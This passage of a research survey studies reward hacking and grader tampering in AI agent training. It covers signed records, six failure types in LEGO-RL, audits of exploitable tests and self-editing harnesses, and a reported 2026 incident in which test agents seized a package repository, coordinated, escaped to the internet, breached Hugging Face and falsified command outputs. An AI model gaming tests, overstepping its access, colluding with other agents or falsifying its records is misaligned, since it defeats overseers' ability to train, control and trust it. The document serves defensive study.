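The main experiment used the key task, whose instruction told the agent not to open two locations that held other services' secrets. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each made eight attempts at the task and eight at the variant, which adds a paragraph restating the limit just before the instructions for the report.

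| Model | Opened a forbidden file, original instruction | Opened a forbidden file, limit restated |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All three | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

After replacing the old key, the agents searched the whole repository for leftover copies. The search opened every file, including the forbidden one, but the agents were not trying to steal anything. Some hid that file from the search results, apparently taking "don't open" to mean "don't display".

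The pooled difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0001), but among the individual models only Haiku's is. The added paragraph both repeated the limit when agents were likely to break it and stated explicitly that searching counts, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. The experiment also covers only one task.

Haiku's eight original attempts show how the signed record would change training. One attempt met every requirement, six finished the job but broke the rule by opening the file, and one opened the file and did not finish the job. A grader that checked only the final state would pass seven attempts, giving each an advantage of +0.38 and the unfinished attempt −2.65, so training would reinforce six attempts that broke the rule. With the signed record, the clean attempt gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. This is only an illustration, because Ghosh did not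 train any model on these rewards.

### How strong the evidence is

Ghosh also reports 127 episodes in which Opus 5.5 attempted eight hardened tasks and never took a shortcut that a grader rewarded. If the episodes were alike, the true rate of rewarded shortcuts could still be as high as about 3%. Only one of the eight tasks is public, and it accounts for 16 of the episodes. The key task isn't among the eight, so the evidence for its grader comes from the gate and the smaller experiment.

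More importantly, Opus had already been trained, so it gained nothing by defeating the grader. Ghosh acknowledges that a policy trained against these graders may find holes that ordinary episodes don't reveal.

Ghosh works at Cygnux Labs, which has a commercial interest in the method. The code is free, but the company keeps eighteen more tasks private. It offers them to other companies under a commercial license and to noncommercial researchers on request. Independent researchers could help by attacking these tasks.

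The method also requires three extra containers for each episode, and every action requires a message to the signer and a new digest of each working file. Agents that rely on one continuous shell session lose it after each command. Less complete defenses are already in use. For example, Du and colleagues control network access with a privileged program that the agent can't modify.

Computing rewards from a signed record still requires judgment about what the recorded actions mean. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so any pass was a cheat. Fixed rules applied to the record caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model judge caught all 55. Each wrongly flagged about five of 202 honest passes. But in three episodes, an agent edited a test, ran it and restored it in the next call. The final files looked untouched, and only the signed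 record showed the edit.

### From the score to the weight update

Ghosh's bundle ends with the reward, so a dishonest employee could still change that reward in the data buffer, or attach a good score to another episode, before the trainer uses it. Nobody appears to have built a complete chain from the grader to the new weights, so what follows is a proposed design. The trainer would need to bind six things together.

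| Item | What to record | A substitution this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Digest of the instruction, image and hidden tests | A score from an easy task appears under a hard one |
| Grader | Digest of the scoring program and its settings | Somebody brings back last week's version, without the February check |
| Episode record | Digest of the signed bundle and a number issued before the episode starts | Somebody submits the bundle of a successful episode twice |
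| Score | The verifier's signature on the score and the other digests | A 0 becomes a 1 in the data buffer |
| Model checkpoint | Digest of the weights that generated the episode | Another model's work passes for the trainee's |
| Update | The scores used and the digests of the weights before and after | The trainer uses different scores from those in the log |

For episode $i$, the verifier could sign one statement that covers the first five items:

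$$s_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(\text{task}_i,\ \text{grader}_i,\ \text{record}_i,\ \text{checkpoint}_i,\ r_i\big)$$

After update $t$, the trainer would add an entry to a log:

$$u_{t+1} = H\big(u_t \,\|\, H(\theta_t) \,\|\, H(\theta_{t+1}) \,\|\, M_t\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the weights before and after the update, and $M_t$ is the Merkle root of the signed scores in the batch. Each entry includes the previous one, so changing an old score would change every later entry. The episode numbers must be in the log before the trainee acts. Otherwise somebody could run 20 episodes, keep 8, and leave no sign of the other 12.

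Parts of this chain have precedents. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a ledger of actions and weight updates, with digests of the weights before and after each update. It warns that an intact ledger doesn't prove that the record came from the stated training procedure. The trainer in the proposed chain could likewise log the right scores but compute the update from different ones. Repeating a random sample of updates, as Liu and Sharma do, would help expose this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties each update to the digests before and after it using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs.

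Linking an episode to a checkpoint is harder in large training systems. In the system that *GLM-5* (2026) describes, the weights can change several times during an episode. The developers log every version involved and discard episodes whose oldest version is too out of date. They consider storing all the old checkpoints infeasible, so an auditor could confirm which digests the log lists but couldn't rerun the corresponding models.

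The chain also has to cover the exact tokens the trainee generated, not just a signed list of commands, because the update changes the probabilities of those tokens. If the trainer saves an episode as text and converts it back into tokens, the token boundaries may shift, and credit may go to the wrong tokens. GLM-5's developers avoid this by recording the original tokens as the model produces them.

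### Zero reward or a dropped episode

Ghosh's verifier gives a reward of 0 to any episode whose record is missing or fails verification. Many training systems instead drop episodes after a sandbox failure. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a run that excluded the model's answer from training after any such failure. GLM-5's developers exclude episodes when the environment crashes. If more than half of the group is still valid, they fill the gaps by repeating valid episodes from it. Otherwise, they drop the whole group.

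Dropping episodes with broken records is risky if the model being trained can break them. In a group of eight episodes where four patches pass and four fail, each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure with an intact record has −1. Suppose one of the failing episodes also breaks its own record.

| Treatment of the broken record | Each pass | Each honest failure | The broken record |
|---|---|---|---|
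| Score it 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Count it as 0 in the group's statistics, but don't learn from it | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Drop it completely | +0.87 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Score it −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

If the trainer drops episodes with broken records, a trainee that breaks the record of a failing episode raises that episode's advantage from −1 to 0. Each update then makes honest failure less likely without directly changing how likely the trainee is to break the record, so its failures will gradually shift toward broken records. Giving the episode a reward of 0 instead of dropping it removes this benefit. A reward of −1 makes breaking the record worse than failing honestly, but it also punishes an honest trainee more when the sandbox crashes.

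Dropping episodes also changes what training optimizes, from the success rate on all episodes to the success rate on graded episodes. A trainee that fixes the date bug half the time could raise its success rate on graded episodes to 100% by breaking the episode's record whenever it fails, without fixing the bug any more often.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a close parallel. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with a length limit and compared ways of handling answers that exceeded it. When they left overlong answers out of the group entirely, the share of such answers rose steadily. Accuracy improved among the answers that fit but fell overall, which the developers call "a form of reward hacking". Counting overlong answers in the group's statistics without learning from them gave intermediate results. The developers kept giving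 overlong answers zero reward.

DeepSWE, an earlier project, recommended excluding interrupted episodes from the update to keep training stable, but *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that doing so made reward fall and training eventually collapse. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) keeps such episodes in the group's statistics but doesn't learn from them, also to avoid instability. All these results concern episodes that hit a limit, so they are only indirect evidence about tampering with records.

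One reason to drop episodes with missing records is that infrastructure often fails for reasons unrelated to the model. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found sandbox-caused failures in roughly 16% of a sample of early episodes. Suppose five of eight patches are correct, but a crash destroys the record of one correct patch. If the trainer scores it 0, the group has four passes and four failures, and the correct patch gets an advantage of −1. If crashes are random, this adds noise but better behavior still has the higher expected reward, whereas if they mostly affect long test runs, the model learns to avoid long test runs.

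*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a more selective training system, which keeps a fixed list of infrastructure failures and retries the grading when one occurs. If there is still no verdict, the system excludes the episode from both the group's statistics and the update. Training stops if too many episodes go without a verdict. The list is the weak point, because compiler crashes and timeouts can both prevent a verdict, and a trainee's code might be able to cause either.

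A lab could decide how to handle a failed episode based on what the trainee could have affected. If a container fails to start, the lab can safely drop the episode because the trainee hasn't acted yet. If the verifier crashes after receiving a valid bundle, the lab can run it again on the same bundle. If the record breaks after the trainee's first action, the reward should be 0 unless evidence from outside the sandbox, such as a power failure that hit many machines at once, explains the loss. Replacing the broken episode with a new attempt isn't enough, because the tokens that broke the record still don't receive a negative advantage.

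### MathLedger's version of the chain

*MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) proposes a chain that extends to the weight update, or at least to a symbolic equivalent. A model attempts mathematical reasoning, and a verifier returns a pass, a failure or an abstention. The system records passing results in an append-only ledger, then hashes the reasoning together with the user interface state and adjusts the model's policy according to the verdict.

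MathLedger keeps failures, abstentions and updates blocked by its rules as evidence in a separate record. This is a useful addition to a reward log because an auditor can also see what did not affect training. The treatment of abstentions is less clear. Abdullah writes that the system is rewarded for knowing what it doesn't know, but it is supposed to minimize the chance of any outcome other than a pass. By that measure, an abstention is as bad as a failure, which is consistent with giving zero reward for a broken record.

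The experiments tested the recording machinery, not the learning. A synthetic stand-in replaced a real proof checker, and its verdicts could not block anything. Runs fluctuated whether learning was on or off, and Abdullah does not claim that learning improved the results. An audit of one snapshot verified all 100 blocks in the ledger.

The two proposals also assume different adversaries. Abdullah wants to expose unrecorded changes to the rules during a run and later reinterpretations of what those rules allowed. The threat model assumes an honest but fallible operator and excludes malicious verifiers and manipulation of the system's runtime environment. The impostor `uvx` manipulates that environment, so MathLedger would record the forged pass and use it to update the policy.

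## What audits, training runs and a 2026 incident show

Models also get around graders in ordinary training runs, where nobody has left the grader vulnerable as an experiment. While building the LEGO-RL training framework, Du and colleagues identified six recurring ways in which the reward stopped reflecting the model's work. They measured four of them before adding defenses.

### Six failures in one training system

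The first three rows of the table describe shortcuts by the model being trained, and the rest describe faults in the environment. The last three columns give a judgment of what each method would have done.

| Failure | Rate | Signed or pinned files | Hermetic build | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainee reads the repository's history | 4.6% to 20.5% | No, because the history is authentic | No, unless the recipe leaves out later commits | Yes, by hiding the history |
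| The trainee edits test files | 2.4% to 19.4% | Yes, if a checker compares digests before grading | No, because the edit comes after the build | Yes, by supplying the tests after the trainee stops |
| The trainee downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | No | No, because it cuts off the network only during the build | Yes, by blocking the network during the episode |
| The grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% of inspected tasks | No, because a faulty grader can have a valid signature | No, because every build repeats the fault | No, because the trainee does nothing wrong |
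| The grader needs the network | Not measured | Partly, because a pin rejects a changed package but can't replace a missing one | Yes, if the image includes the packages | No |
| The repository build is incomplete | Not measured | No | Yes, if the build stops at the first error | No |

Checking digests would have caught one of the four measured failures, and restricting access would have prevented that one and two others. The defenses in LEGO-RL mostly restrict access. The framework reduces the repository's history to a single commit while the trainee works, blocks the network with a firewall the trainee can't change, withholds the tests until grading, and undoes any edits to test files. The last step needs a trustworthy copy of the original files, which the framework could verify against a signed manifest.

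Some of the history reading may have been innocent, since engineers also read old commits to understand code. But the rates are high enough to affect training. If episodes were independent, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one that reads the history would be between 31% and 84%.

None of the three methods catches the grader that applies the reference fix itself. It probably does the least harm, though, because a group of identical scores provides no training signal. A lab can find such graders by running each one on the unmodified repository, which should score 0.

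Incomplete builds can look like a decline in the model's performance. In one run, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, and only 60 of 172 episodes had reached grading. Du and colleagues traced the drop to a fault in task setup.

The hermetic measures added little overhead. Packaging the grader's tools in the image raised the median grading time from 2.72 to 3.81 seconds, but the developers kept the change because it made rewards reproducible. Building the images in advance cut the median setup time from 36.2 seconds to about one second.

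The framework still gives a trainee an incentive to cause timeouts, because it drops episodes that end in timeouts or setup failures. By causing a timeout, the trainee can avoid a negative advantage for that episode. Dropped episodes made up between 2.4% and 7.1% of the total, depending on the agent program.

All the rates predate the defenses, so they show the size of the problem but not how much the defenses reduced it. The training experiments also used only one model, and Du and colleagues don't claim that their defenses would withstand every exploit.

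### Tests that accept wrong patches

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026; first version June, third version November) measures how often a task's tests accept a patch that doesn't fix the bug. Nobody had altered the graders it studied.

The main sample was 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each audit had three steps:

1. An attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
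2. The patches that the attacker was fairly confident about ran against the tests in the task's own container.
3. If a patch passed, another model wrote a program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran this program on both the patch and the reference fix, and counted the task as exploitable if the results differed.

| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable on an input the bug report describes |
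|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because two correct fixes can behave differently on inputs the bug report doesn't cover. The bottom row is closest to a trainee's position, although a trainee often can't see the tests either. The rates for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. With the same tests and prompt, the stronger attacker found more than twice as many exploitable tasks, so a lab that audits its graders with last year's model will probably underestimate how many tasks are exploitable.

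The first version of the paper gave a rate of 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted as exploitable, the attacker had passed only by submitting the reference fix. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. In a second environment, R2E-Gym, between two and four of 16 tasks were exploitable.

These rates measure what an attacker can do. Rajan also examined 5,016 successful attempts by models that had not been told to cheat. Other developers had used these attempts to fine-tune a coding agent, and had kept each one because its patch passed the tests, so the tests had acted much like a reward. Of 873 patches that Rajan compared with the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on an input the bug report describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and further model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labeled the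 cases. One of the wrong patches recognized the random seeds used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table.

The same check found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% of 384 from a newer NVIDIA dataset. Signing the tests would not have helped, because they were authentic.

In well-isolated environments, weak tests may now be a bigger vulnerability than tampering. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan also asked a model to attack the test runner, the reward file and other parts of the grading system. These attacks failed, apart from one that bypassed a proof checker. Yet on SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it, the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks accepted a wrong solution. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so this is only a rough comparison.

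Weak tests were hard to repair. A model wrote new tests to block the known exploits, but 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. In one run, a model judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. These failures are another reason to run a grader on correct and wrong patches before signing it. Such checks need not be expensive, since the API calls for the SWE-bench checks cost $14.36.

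Rajan's own software also had an integrity failure. Some of the repair runs read the attack patches from a results file by position, and a later run had regenerated that file. 19 of the 20 patches they used therefore differed from the ones Rajan had verified, and the program reported no error. Supply chain methods are well suited to this kind of accident, since recording the file's digest and checking it before each run would have exposed the mistake.

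### Agents that rewrite their own scoring code

Wang and colleagues audited self-improving agents that edit their own harness. A selection step keeps the versions that score best. The model's weights do not change, but a version that inflates its score is more likely to be kept, much as training makes a rewarded forgery more likely.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
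|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

ScientistOne is a borderline case, because its agents edit shared workspaces and not their own harness.

The language model GPT-5.6 Luna produced all of these findings. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real harness changes. In each pair, one edit broke a rule and the other was a harmless edit with the same apparent purpose. When the model had to find the rule-breaking edits itself, it located 74.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

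An iteration can contain many edits, and each harmless edit has a 6.3% chance of raising a false alarm. An iteration with three harmless edits therefore has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could account for AFlow's rate. They could also account for HyperAgents' rate if a typical iteration contained about 20 harmless edits, and for ADAS's if it contained about 29.

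Other evidence suggests that many of the findings are real. The planted harmless edits deliberately resembled tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. If random false alarms were frequent enough to flag 84.6% of ADAS's iterations, they would produce about 1.8 findings per iteration, but the audit found only 1.12. That argument is weaker if the auditor tends to stop after one finding. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted violations, which would make the true rates higher. The audit is good evidence that these systems tamper with their harnesses, but the percentages are too uncertain to rank the systems.

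GPT-5.6 Sol, a more expensive auditor, still made errors. It found 86.7% of the planted violations but wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits, and its test cost $244 instead of about $8.

Selection did not remove the suspected tampering. The best final agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some findings appeared in the first ten iterations and lasted through runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

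If the agent is supposed to improve the harness, the operator can't pin all of it by digest, but can still pin the parts that score attempts and record results, and run them where the agent can't edit them. This would address much of the problem in HyperAgents, where 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. It would help less with ADAS, where the largest share of findings concerned how the harness runs attempts. Nearly half of AFlow's findings involved attributing something to the wrong version, run or source. Signed provenance would help there, because it could tie each score to the digest of the version that produced it.

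### A package repository that agents took over

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' route back to a package repository inside OpenAI's research environment. The repository let containers install software without contacting public package registries, and the agents were supposed to use it only for that.

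- **May.** During a training run, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the repository asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and started exchanging messages. They all had the same credentials for installing packages, so they didn't need to break in. Later that month, agents also used the repository to reach the internet.
- **Late June.** Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
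- **Early July.** Heavy traffic from the agents made the repository unavailable. Engineers discovered the takeover, rebuilt the repository and resumed the evaluations on July 7.
- **July 8 to 13.** Agents found another flaw, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 19 and 20.** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in.

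Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to cheat on their tests. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject improper solutions. No such check existed. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, and the scoring program would have accepted them without any tampering.

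Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits Thaman's finding that agents cheat more on harder tasks. Removing broken tasks would probably have reduced the cheating, but it would not have closed any of the security holes.

OpenAI also reviewed the earlier training of the models involved and found cases where similar behavior had earned rewards. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original, copied the library and received a positive reward. During one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, the model began probing off-limits infrastructure more often. This is direct evidence from OpenAI's own training that such behavior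 can earn rewards and spread, though it doesn't prove that the rewards caused the whole increase.

Most of the cheating OpenAI found in training was simpler and involved looking up answers on public websites or in version history. Reading version history also had the highest rate of any shortcut in Du and colleagues' table. Exposing answers in either place is a failure of confidentiality, which digests and signatures don't protect.

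### The registry as part of the trusted computing base

A lab might grade the date task in a separate container but still share one package repository between that container and the trainee's sandbox. If `test.sh` installs `pytest` from the repository, anyone with administrator access to it can supply a doctored test runner to every grading container. The repository is therefore part of the grader's trusted computing base, even if diagrams of the grading pipeline omit it.

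During the incident, agents got the repository to store their own content under the name of a trusted container image. A container that requested the image by name could have received the agents' version. Pinning the image by digest would have exposed the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload used it.

A lab that pins every image and package by digest, and stores the digests outside the repository, no longer has to trust the repository to deliver the right files. But it still depends on the repository to keep sandboxed agents contained. OpenAI's repository had an outside connection that the sandboxes lacked, so a flaw in it gave the agents a way out. Valid signatures on every package would not have prevented this.

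Signatures also failed to protect the repository itself. Agents obtained its key for signing administrators' access tokens and used it to make valid tokens. They found several previously unknown flaws in the process, so a safeguard like SLSA's Build Level 3, which assumes that most adversaries can't find such a flaw, might not have stopped them.

The simplest protection is to preinstall the packages in the image, so that neither the sandbox nor the grader needs a repository. If the trainee must install packages, the lab can give sandboxes a separate repository that holds nothing the graders use. Each episode should have its own credentials, and nothing that one episode writes should be visible to another. The message board began because episodes could see what others had written to the repository.

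### OpenAI's remedies

During its response, OpenAI removed the repository from the environment where the agents ran. Its OpenAI plan for preventing another incident has four parts:

- *Security.* OpenAI is restricting outbound network access, running high-risk code in virtual machines, and isolating or replacing the services that this code can reach. It also plans to use its own models to test these defenses regularly.
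- *Monitoring.* Automated monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning.
- *Alignment training.* Additional reward models are meant to discourage unsafe behavior, and OpenAI is setting thresholds for intervening in a training run.
- *Incident response.* New rules will define which behavior staff must escalate and who can stop an activity.

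The plan does not include signed artifacts, provenance records or pinning by digest. Its priorities make sense for this incident, because the agents mainly exploited network paths and shared services. Pinning would still be an easy addition, given the substituted image. The new reward models will become part of the grading pipeline, so their weights and prompts will need protection too.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert in June had already identified suspicious activity, and the evaluation continued. Under the new rules, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

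### Two accounts of the altered records

OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR and Redwood found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, though only in small tests.

The statements are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log entry after the system recorded it. The agents falsified the results of some commands before the system logged them. METR looked for changes to existing entries and found no successful ones.

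The two accounts conflict if OpenAI means that its graders and monitors would have detected what the agents actually did. The transcripts that METR examined contained false results, so a monitor reading the same transcripts would have received those false results too. There is no conflict if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record that the agents couldn't influence, but neither report describes one clearly enough to settle the question. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not respond to its wording.

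The scores were unaffected in either case, because OpenAI did not use a grader that read transcripts in this evaluation. Scores might be affected in a training run where a language model judge reads them. The agents in this incident had broken out of their containers and taken control of the software that carried out their commands. If a trainee can falsify a command's output before it reaches the log, a signature added afterward only protects the false output from later changes. Ghosh's signed records have the same weakness when their information comes from a machine the trainee controls.

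### What the investigations could miss

Outsiders know about the incident largely because the companies involved chose to publish details. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it in August.

OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. It chose the period under review, which excluded the message boards in earlier training runs, and it could remove nonpublic information from the published text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside scrutiny influenced their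 decisions about drafting and redactions.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they say they might have missed it if it had. A review by a model from another family would have been better evidence, just as a rebuild by an independent party is.

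None of the counts include undetected tampering. METR's automated search found 96 altered transcripts, but it missed at least one case the investigators knew about, and more skillful alterations would have been harder to spot. Some transcripts also lacked part of the agent's activity. Du and colleagues could measure only the failures they had identified.

A lab could estimate how many alterations its auditors miss by planting known ones in copies of its logs and counting how many the auditors find, as Wang and colleagues did with harness edits. If the auditors found 75 of 100 planted alterations and 30 real ones, the lab might estimate a total of about 40 real ones. The estimate would be too low if the trainee's alterations were harder to detect than the planted ones, which is likely if earlier training has penalized the obvious kinds.
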